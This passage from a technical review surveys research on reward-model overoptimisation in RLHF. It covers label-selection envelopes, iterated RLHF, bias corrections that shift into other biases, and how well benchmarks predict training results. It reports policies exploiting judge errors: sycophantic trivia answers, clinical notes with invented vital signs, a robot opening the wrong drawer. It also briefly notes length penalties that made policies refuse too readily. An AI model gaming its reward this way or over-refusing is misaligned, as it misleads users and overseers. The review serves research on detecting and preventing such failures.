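Suppose the set contains every reward whose difference from j varies by at most S points between responses. The envelope then starts from π_j, the policy optimised against the uncorrected judge, multiplies the odds of each response by e^(tS), and rescales the results. With tS = 3, a response with a probability of 90% rises to 99.5% before rescaling and one with a probability of 1% rises to 17%, so the first goes from 90 times as likely as the second to about six times as likely. The envelope still gives more weight to the responses that optimisation would produce, but rarer ones have a reasonable chance of being labelled. The version in the experiments also limits the typical size of the judge's error.

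Sampling from the envelope can be difficult. One method draws responses from π_j and is more likely to keep the rarer ones. It worked in the clinical experiment described below, but in some simulations it would have needed more than 10^45 draws for each response it kept. The alternative is to train a policy with a bonus for rare responses. Dandapanthula and colleagues have shown this only on small problems where they could list every response.

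Their main theoretical example concerns rare bad outputs. Suppose a model gives a good response 99% of the time and otherwise gives one of 50 equally likely bad ones. The judge correctly scores the good response 0 but gives each bad one +1 instead of its true reward of −1. On the model's own responses, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.04. Yet optimising against the judge at t = 10 makes 99.6% of responses bad.

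In the example, a label corrects the judge's score for one response only. If every labelled response were bad, it would take about 225 labels on average to cover all 50 bad responses. The original model gives a bad response one time in 100, so labelling its outputs would take about 22,500 labels. Under the envelope, each bad response has a probability of at least 1/102, and about 460 labels are enough. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that no other distribution needs fewer labels than the envelope, up to a constant factor.

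The assumption that labels don't generalise makes the original model's outputs look especially uninformative. If the judge could learn from one label that all 50 responses share the same fault, finding an example among the original model's outputs would take only about 100 labels on average. Most reward models generalise partly, so the envelope's real advantage probably lies between these two cases.

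Dandapanthula and colleagues' sycophancy experiment closely resembles this example. Qwen3.8-27B chose between two answers to a trivia question after the user had tentatively suggested the wrong one. The prompt included a relevant fact, and before optimisation the model chose wrongly only 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same model, instructed to reward agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge at t = 4 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The true reward was correctness, which the researchers had checked against published sources.

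After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% when the answers were drawn from the original model, but had fallen to 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. This was partly because the original model kept giving the same correct answers, so many of its labels were repeats. But the envelope also did better with the same number of distinct answers. When 58 of the 116 possible answers had labels, the error rate was 36.9% for the original model and 19.4% for the envelope.

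With only two possible answers, the optimised policies could be calculated exactly, so the experiment involved no training. It confirms the arithmetic of rare bad outputs in a case designed to have them, but it doesn't show how often real reward models have errors of this kind.

**Clinical notes.** The other experiment used trained policies. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and Qwen3-8B scored them for completeness. The rubric gave credit for documented vital signs, so it also rewarded invented ones. In one conversation the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other values, and Qwen3-8B gave it 18 out of 18.

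Physicians did not review the notes. A larger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, stood in for them and supplied the reference ratings. Another model rewrote the rubric after seeing eight notes with these ratings, drawn either from the original model or from the envelope. Dandapanthula and colleagues then trained the note-writing model against the new rubric with DPO. They ran this whole procedure three times for each source of notes, with newly drawn notes and a newly written rubric each time. These are the average results after 128 updates:

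| | Before training | Rubric from the original model's notes | Rubric from envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, rated by GPT-5.6 Terra (0 to 1) | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |
| Completeness, rated by the original judge (0 to 1) | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.852 |

Optimising with the rubric from the original model's notes raised completeness but lowered quality, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. The envelope labels prevented this, but quality rose by only 0.007, well within the margin of error.

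The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in invented vital signs is about 5 to 41 percentage points, and one of the three training runs produced 26 of the 38 bad notes counted in the 19.8% figure. After 32 updates there was no difference. However, an earlier experiment with older models gave a similar result, with 17.4% against 0.2% in 1,600 notes from each policy, though from only one training run.

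The rubrics from the original model's notes also penalised invented vital signs, but they only capped or reduced the relevant score, while the envelope rubrics set it to zero. Eight ordinary notes were therefore enough to identify the problem, though apparently not to show how serious it was.

The envelope itself was probably also unnecessary here. Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled notes from π_j directly, without the extra weight on rare responses. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had three or more invented vital signs, compared with 4 when they used the envelope and 29 when they labelled the original model's notes. The two better methods each selected 24 notes, 17 of which were the same. The benefit evidently came from labelling the kind of notes that optimisation produces. The envelope's extra weighting helped more in simulations where the judge overrated several bad responses by different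 amounts. There, π_j mostly produced the most overrated response, so labelling its outputs left the other errors uncorrected.

**Searching for the reward model's errors.** Developers can also look for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, whether or not the policy would produce them. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM. REFORM uses a policy trained on the preferences to write an answer token by token, choosing from the likely tokens those that lower the reward model's score. This should produce a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and chooses tokens that raise the score. It then adds the wrongly ranked answers to the training data without asking anyone to label them.

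Pathmanathan and Huang searched for errors around only 5% of the original comparisons. The new reward models were generally less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelling, but not to capitalisation. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Policies trained with the new reward models gave slightly less harmful answers, as judged by Google's Gemini. These results are encouraging, but Pathmanathan and Huang did not track true reward as optimisation continued, so we can't tell whether overoptimisation decreased. A comparison with the same number of ordinary extra pairs would also have helped to show whether the changes came from where the new pairs were placed or from how many were added.

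According to Dandapanthula and colleagues, *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the harm to high-reward outputs that the original model rarely gives, and covers these outputs with rubrics written using examples from elsewhere. Dandapanthula and colleagues class *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) with methods that use the model's uncertainty to choose what to label. Such methods may miss errors the reward model is confident about, like the high score for the invented vital signs.

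### New comparisons during training

Optimisation may exploit new errors in the reward model once annotators have corrected the old ones, so many developers use iterated RLHF. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's answers, train a new reward model and optimise the policy again. Bai and colleagues adopted this approach in 2022 because their reward model was unreliable on high-scoring answers, where it had little data.

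Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and 70-million-parameter reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled 1,000 new comparisons. Wolf and colleagues reset the policy to its starting point before every round. They compared reward models trained on the latest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of 1,000 spread over all rounds, and on everything collected so far, which came to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round.

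In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive under all three methods, even at large distances. Two of the methods kept the training set at 1,000 comparisons, so a larger dataset can't explain their improvement. Training on all 4,000 worked better still, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This suggests both newer data and more data helped. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

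The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, so we can't tell how much of the best result came from quantity alone. Limiting each training set to 1,000 comparisons doesn't keep the total fixed either, because the gold model had supplied 4,000 labels by the end and the earlier ones had influenced which answers the policy wrote. A training set of 1,000 comparisons is also very small. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than 2,000 were barely better than chance. Newer data might make less difference to a reward model that had started with enough data.

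New labels did not fix a policy that was already badly overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead of returning to the starting point, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy's answers had become much less varied by then, so comparing them probably provided less information. Averaging the old policy with the new one before each round worked better, but the runs that had overoptimised most still did not recover.

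In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to get the benefit of new comparisons by reweighting old ones. If a reward model can't represent the true reward exactly, its best approximation depends on which answers it has to fit. In the worked example, the true reward is a − c² and the reward model is linear in a and c. The model should give c a weight of about 0 when fitted to answers with confidence near 0, and about −4 when fitted to answers with confidence near 2, which would discourage further increases in confidence.

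Their method trains the policy for a while and then refits the reward model to the old comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. The correct weight for a pair is

w = π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) / (π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x))

When a 1-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, the method's summaries beat the reference summaries in 73.6% of comparisons, against 62.9% for ordinary PPO. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the summaries. When GPT-4.1 Nano provided the labels and judgements instead, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%.

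The reweighting probably explains little of this. For long answers the weights vary enormously. If both answers in a pair have become 10 nats more likely, w is e^20, or about 485 million. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised w to the power 0.001, which turns 485 million into 1.02. Almost every pair then had nearly the same weight, and powers up to 0.03 did not improve the results.

After each stage, the method also resets the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one training run per method, this change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The KL change therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. Refitting the reward model may have contributed the rest, but four points is a small difference given that win rates under ordinary PPO had a standard deviation of 2.7 points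 between runs.

**Labels from the reward model's own scores.** *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, which updates the reward model at every training step. R2M takes several answers to a prompt and trains the reward model to prefer the answer it scores highest over the one it scores lowest. It also gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states.

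With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, R2M raised the win rate on a standard chat benchmark from 32.6% to 39.4%, as judged by a language model. Updating only the reward model's final layer on its own labels, without the hidden states, gave 33.9%, so the hidden states seem to account for most of the gain. In the worked example, labelling a pair of equally accurate answers with the reward a + 0.5c would usually favour the more confident one, and training on that label would reinforce the error. R2M does not test whether new comparisons reduce overoptimisation, though it may well improve a reward model in other ways.

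### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these experiments used human judgements to evaluate the optimised policies, and only the trivia experiment tracked coverage directly:

| Experiment | Number of labels held fixed? | Coverage measured? | True reward for the optimised policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root-of-log law | No, it was the variable | No | 70B reward model |
| Envelope, trivia | Yes | Yes, by counting the distinct answers with labels | Verified answers |
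| Envelope, clinical notes | Yes | No, only the effect on the policy | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| REFORM | No, it added some automatic labels | No | Gemini |
| Iterated RLHF | For each reward model, in two of three versions | No | 7B reward model |
| Off-policy correction | Yes, it added none | No | 8B reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano |
| R2M | No, it added labels from its own scores | No | Language-model judge |

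A better experiment would separate the number of comparisons, their placement and their timing. It would need four reward-model datasets, all with human labels and the same prompts:

| Dataset | Comparisons | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Initial policy |
| B | 40,000 | Initial policy |
| C | 40,000 | 10,000 from the initial policy and 30,000 from a trial policy optimised against the reward model from A |
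| D | 40,000 | 10,000 from the initial policy and 10,000 from the latest policy in each of three further rounds |

Comparing the results from datasets A and B would measure the effect of dataset size. B and C are the same size, so a difference between their results would come from where the comparisons are placed. D differs from C in that its later comparisons follow the policy as it changes.

Every final policy should start from the same model, because Wolf and colleagues found that damage carries over between rounds. The KL penalty should use that model as its reference, since Ackermann and colleagues obtained most of their gain by changing the reference model. The reward models should receive the same number of updates, so that those trained on larger datasets don't benefit from longer training.

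Researchers would then measure each policy's coverage coefficient at several distances from the initial policy, using features from one fixed model. At the same distances, people with enough time to check the answers would compare each policy's answers with the initial policy's. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in win rate takes about 1,600 judgements per policy at each distance, or 32,000 for four policies and five distances. The datasets share their first 10,000 comparisons, so they need 100,000 labels in total. A single full run would need fewer than half as many labels as Aouad and colleagues obtained from the gold model, but the results above suggest that the policy training must be repeated several times, which would add to the work.

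The runs should continue well past the peak in human approval. Better coverage has reduced overoptimisation if approval under C or D then levels off or falls much more slowly, but has only postponed it if the peak moves further out and approval falls just as steeply afterwards. If the coverage coefficient improves while the approval curve stays the same, the likely causes are features that the reward model lacks or mistakes that the annotators share.

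## Do robustness tests on fixed data predict what optimisation will do?

Few developers have the resources to run an experiment like that for every reward model they train. They usually test the reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses instead. If it ranks the responses correctly, or if a correction has removed its preference for long answers, they call it robust and optimise a policy against it. They are inferring from the fixed test set (the audit distribution) how the reward model will behave on the responses a policy gives after optimisation (the policy-induced distribution). This inference can fail. In the worked example, the reward a + 0.5c correctly ranks every pair of equally confident responses, but optimising against it still loses the whole gain by the time optimisation reaches 10 nats.

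### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) showed that limiting a reward model's average error does not, in general, guarantee low regret. Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that optimisation produces.

Let D(y) be the probability that response y appears in the test set, and let ε be the reward model's average absolute error on that set. If optimisation settles on the wrong response, the regret is at most the error on that response plus the error on the best one. Each of these errors contributes to ε in proportion to its probability, so

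regret ≤ ε / D_min

where D_min is the probability of the rarest response. If the test distribution is fixed and includes every response, a small enough error does guarantee low regret. With 100 equally likely responses, an average error of 0.001 limits regret to 0.1. But most of the answers a language model could write never appear in any test set, so D_min is effectively zero.

For any fixed level of average error, a serious mistake can also go undetected if the response it affects is rare enough in the test distribution. Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the test responses and has a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. All the others have a true reward of 0.9 and correct scores. The average error is 0.001, and 99.8% of random pairs don't contain the bad response. A policy that maximises the score always gives the bad response, so its true reward is 0 instead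 of 0.9.

A KL penalty may not help if the test responses came from another model. If the reference policy gives the bad response 10% of the time, optimisation with β = 0.05 raises that to 45%, and the average true reward falls from 0.81 to 0.49.

### What can happen when developers remove a bias

Lamparth and colleagues study reward models that someone has already corrected. A typical correction measures several features of each response in the audit set, such as length and stated confidence, and fits the reward model's scores as a weighted sum of them. It then subtracts the length term:

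corrected reward = r − g · length

where g is the fitted weight on length. In the audit set, the corrected reward has no linear dependence on length left, and its dependence on the other features is the same as before. This follows from the arithmetic, so a test for length bias on the same data is bound to pass.

Optimisation takes place on responses outside the fixed data, where the features may be correlated differently. To classify the outcome, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimised against the corrected reward with the one optimised against the original. They check whether true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature shifted. A feature is spurious if the true reward in the audit set does not depend on it once the other features are known.

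| True reward | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The paper's main theorem shows that no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a bias substitution or an overcorrection. This holds even if the score uses the true reward of every response in the set. The theorem therefore covers ranking accuracy, win rates between fixed responses and any combination of such measures.

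The proof keeps everything fixed except the reference policy. A similar example is easy to calculate. Suppose the true reward is accuracy a, and the reward model has learned a + 0.5ℓ + 0.5c, where ℓ is length and c is confidence. In the audit set the three features are independent and standard normal, and the correction removes 0.5ℓ. An exponential tilt of strength t moves the average of each feature by t times its covariance with the reward. At t = 2, removing 0.5ℓ therefore lowers each feature's average by exactly its covariance with length under the reference policy. If all features have variance 1 there too, length always falls by one standard deviation, but the other changes depend on the policy:

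| Correlation of length with accuracy | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | Harmful bias substitution |
| +0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | Overcorrection |

All four rows have the same audit set, reward model, correction and true reward, so every audit score is the same.

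The theorem requires that the audit responses not come from the reference policy. If they did, the correlations in the table would be visible in the data. With unlimited responses to each prompt, researchers could calculate what the optimised policy would do by weighting each response by exp(r/β). With a limited sample, this works only for light optimisation, because the sample must include the responses that optimisation will favour.

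A companion theorem shows that measuring the features and the true reward under both optimised policies is enough to distinguish the outcomes. This is true almost by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes. The theorem is useful for deciding what to measure, and it also applies to DPO, but it doesn't provide the true reward or a complete list of spurious features.

Ranking metrics also don't change when the reward is rescaled, but rescaling affects the policy in the same way as changing the KL coefficient β. Corrections usually change the spread of the rewards, so a corrected reward may appear to work better or worse only because the KL penalty has become relatively stronger or weaker.

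### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To see whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, the method on which Dr.GRPO is based, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. They repeated the training four times at each setting. They tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and open-ended trivia questions (TriviaQA). The policies also stated the probability that each trivia answer was right.

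| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Someone who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers.

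The fall in accuracy is better established than the substitution. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of this came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Overcorrection with a small side effect on confidence would fit these numbers almost as well, and Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the policy was exploiting a reward for confidence. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment covers only one policy and one reward model, though Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar case in which Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a length penalty on three other models and found that the policies refused requests too readily.

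### Two published corrections and a survey

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it, while Fein and colleagues' method deletes a length direction from the reward model's features. For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 responses, and each of five reward models chose the best one before and after correction.

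On general instructions, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to different prompts. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average absolute correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three reward models that had favoured longer answers favoured shorter ones after calibration.

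The effect on the chosen responses was mixed. Responses chosen after calibration won between 48.2% and 51.2% of comparisons against those chosen before it, depending on the reward model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point with the other four. Deleting the length direction gave win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% with four reward models, but 46.2% with the fifth.

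These effects are mostly small. The comparison between the two methods also isn't neutral, because Fein and Lamparth helped develop the second method and the team ran calibration at one untuned setting. Still, the near-zero pooled correlation didn't show which reward models would choose worse answers.

Their survey of 30 published works on reducing such biases found none with enough evidence to show that its correction worked. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test. Twelve reported better results from optimised policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on true reward. The standard is demanding, and many of the 30 corrections may work well even though the evidence falls short of it.

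### How well benchmarks predict training results

An impossibility theorem shows what can happen but not how often. The four reference policies in the proof were chosen to give four different outcomes, and real policies may resemble each other much more. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well a benchmark score predicts what optimisation will do.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran the most systematic study of this question. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. For every pair, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of ranked responses, with the share of the possible gain in gold reward that a policy achieved when optimised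 against it.

Accuracy had a Kendall correlation of 0.66 with this result under best-of-n and 0.47 under PPO. This means the more accurate of two reward models also produced the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-n and 73% under PPO, compared with 50% by guessing. Accuracy is therefore useful, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies.

Drawing the test responses from the policy to be optimised did not reliably help. It lowered the rank correlation under best-of-n from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised it slightly under PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65. The quality of the responses mattered more. Under PPO, the most informative pairs matched one of the best responses with a middling one, presumably because PPO moves the policy into that range.

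This experiment probably overstates how well benchmarks predict the results of optimisation. The ten reward models differed mainly in how much random noise their labels contained, and accuracy is well suited to measuring that noise. Reward models with different missing directions could have the same accuracy but fail in different ways.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts. Most have one correct response and three incorrect ones, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk that overlap with other tests inflates the correlations. Malik and colleagues report that scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results, but describe the score only as "a helpful signal" for PPO. A reward model from a different model family than the policy could give much worse results than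 expected from its score. This fits the theorem, in which the outcome depends on the reference policy.

The highest-scoring reward model in their results, at 84.1%, is the same Skywork model that Lamparth and colleagues used. The length-penalty experiment doesn't refute this score, since the policy lost accuracy only after the researchers had changed the reward. But a reward model with a high score can still be exploitable. Lamparth and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this model on 17 attributes and found that it rewarded 10 that a language-model judge disfavoured, including triple spaces between words and an invented quotation. A policy would not necessarily learn to produce them.

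Benchmarks can separate good reward models from bad ones, but they are least reliable for choosing among the best. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between the RewardBench scores of top models and the results of RLHF. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used four reward models to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) gave the worst average result, and one that scored 73.6 gave the best. The four averages differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so the ranking may be due to chance.

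A benchmark can also miss an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2023) in which extra training on contrasting instructions changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point. Yet human raters found the policy trained on the new reward model useful 57.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the policy trained on the original.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a likely reason for such mismatches. During training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, and these may differ greatly from the responses in a benchmark.

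### Two checks that passed while a failure spread

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a robotics failure that the usual checks on a reward model and on training both missed. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that judges from camera images whether a robot has followed an instruction. Developers generally trust such a model if it scores successes higher than failures and if the success rate rises during training.

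Robometer passed both checks. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, and training with it raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. But the rate at which the robot opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When Luo and colleagues trained on the simulator's own record of success instead, the success rate rose by 13.9 points. The wrong-drawer rate rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the wrong-drawer rate was 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

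The 85% figure hid the problem because it averages over two kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, and Robometer ranked successes above them only 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It ranked successes above the other failures, in most of which the robot made little progress, 91% of the time. The overall figure is 0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91%, or about 85%.

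The exponential tilt explains why the failure spread. If p is the probability of an outcome and t = 1/β, then at the start of optimisation

rate of change of log p with t = average reward of the outcome − average reward of all outcomes

Before training, successes had an average reward of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. Successes scored slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, but both were well above the overall average, so both were bound to become more common at first.

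This suggests a check that developers can run before training. They let the initial policy attempt the task, label the outcomes, and compare the average reward of a particular failure with that of the attempts it could replace. Predictions based on this check were correct for all nine sets of training runs, and Luo and colleagues made seven of them beforehand. In a task with three arrangements of cubes, they predicted that training would make the policy stack the wrong cube more often in only one arrangement. The rate rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

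In another group of drawer experiments, the change in wrong-drawer failures had a correlation of 0.80 with the gap in average reward, but only 0.10 with the reward model's ability to rank successes above those failures. The reward-gap check is also a test on fixed data, but it uses the initial policy's own behaviour and measures the size of the rewards as well as their order. That may explain why it worked when Wen, Lou and colleagues gained little from testing accuracy on the policy's own responses.

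The test covers only failures that someone has thought of in advance, and its rule is exact only for light optimisation. Under stronger optimisation, the outcomes with the very highest scores dominate. In two of the drawer runs, wrong-drawer failures became common enough to lower the success rate.

### A robustness claim backed partly by policy training

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines tests on fixed data with policy training. It defines over-optimisation as a reward model's accuracy rising on its training data but stalling or falling on new prompts or on responses from new models. This is overfitting by Lambert's distinction, and a reward model could avoid it completely and still be exploitable.

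Their remedy adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss, which discourages extreme scores. It resembles the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to fix each reward model's baseline. Reward models trained this way were more accurate on all four test sets, including one with new prompts and responses from new models.

Hong and colleagues then optimised policies against the new and the ordinary reward models. The policy trained with the new reward model agreed better with a gold model. In a larger test with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the new reward model led to answers that were 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark judged by a language model.

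This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, but the headline results leave two questions open. In the length-penalty experiment, answers were only 17% shorter but much less factually accurate, and a chat benchmark might not detect that loss. Also, if discouraging extreme scores narrows their spread, the same β restrains the policy more, so part of the gain could come from lighter optimisation. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence would separate that part from the rest of the gain.

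*reWordBench* (2025) provides similar support. It tests whether reward models keep their rankings when the wording or format of the input changes. A reward model trained with extra regularisation was more robust on most of these tests, and a language-model judge also preferred the outputs produced using it.

### What tests on the optimised policy still miss

Measuring an optimised policy reveals changes only in the features that someone chose to measure. Averages can also hide a change, for instance if a policy becomes overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Rare exploits are easy to miss, especially with methods that try to predict the result of training from a small sample.

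Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) developed such a method, PoEM. It starts with several policies already trained on other rewards from the same reference policy, π₀. As in DPO, each policy's log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward. PoEM scores a small set of responses with the new reward, fits those scores as a weighted sum of the implicit rewards, and combines the policies with the same weights. A coverage score measures how well the sum fits held-out responses, which indicates whether to trust the prediction.

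Only 3 of 23 predictions with good coverage scores failed, compared with 15 of 27 with poor scores. Hamidieh and colleagues counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half of the trained policy's gain in reward and was also no closer to that policy than the reference policy was. They did not test whether the method can predict unintended effects, such as rare failures missing from the sample, and they warn that an exploit like this could make a prediction fail despite good coverage.

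A test on fixed data can miss a response that optimisation makes much more common. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain response once in a million times, and the reward model scores it one point above everything else. A sample of 10,000 responses from the reference policy has a 1% chance of containing it. At β = 0.1, optimisation makes it about 22,000 times as likely, so the optimised policy gives it about 2% of the time. A sample of 200 responses from the optimised policy then has about a 99% chance of including it. This is a strong reason to test the policy after training, even when a prediction looks good. But if an exploit is still as rare as one in 10,000 after training, finding it with 95% probability takes about 30,000 responses.

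### What a robustness claim should report

Lamparth and colleagues provide a checklist for work that claims to have removed a bias. Combined with the other evidence, it suggests that a robustness claim should report:

- how true reward changed under optimisation, as measured by people or by a judge that does not rely on the same criteria as the reward;
- results for at least two reference policies from different model families, because the same correction can help one and harm another;
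- the optimisation method and the KL divergence reached, including some results from stronger optimisation than developers plan to use;
- changes in a stated list of other features, with at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and separate rates for important kinds of failure;
- the spread of the reward scores before and after any correction;
- the number of training runs and of responses examined, which determines how rare a failure the test could have found.

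If true reward falls after a correction, Lamparth and colleagues also recommend trying weaker versions of the correction. If subtracting half of the length term raises true reward, the full correction was too strong. If no amount helps, length probably carried real information about quality, and rescaling the correction won't recover that information.

Even a claim that meets all these conditions covers only the features that were measured. Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend claiming "no substitution within the measured panel" instead of "no substitution".
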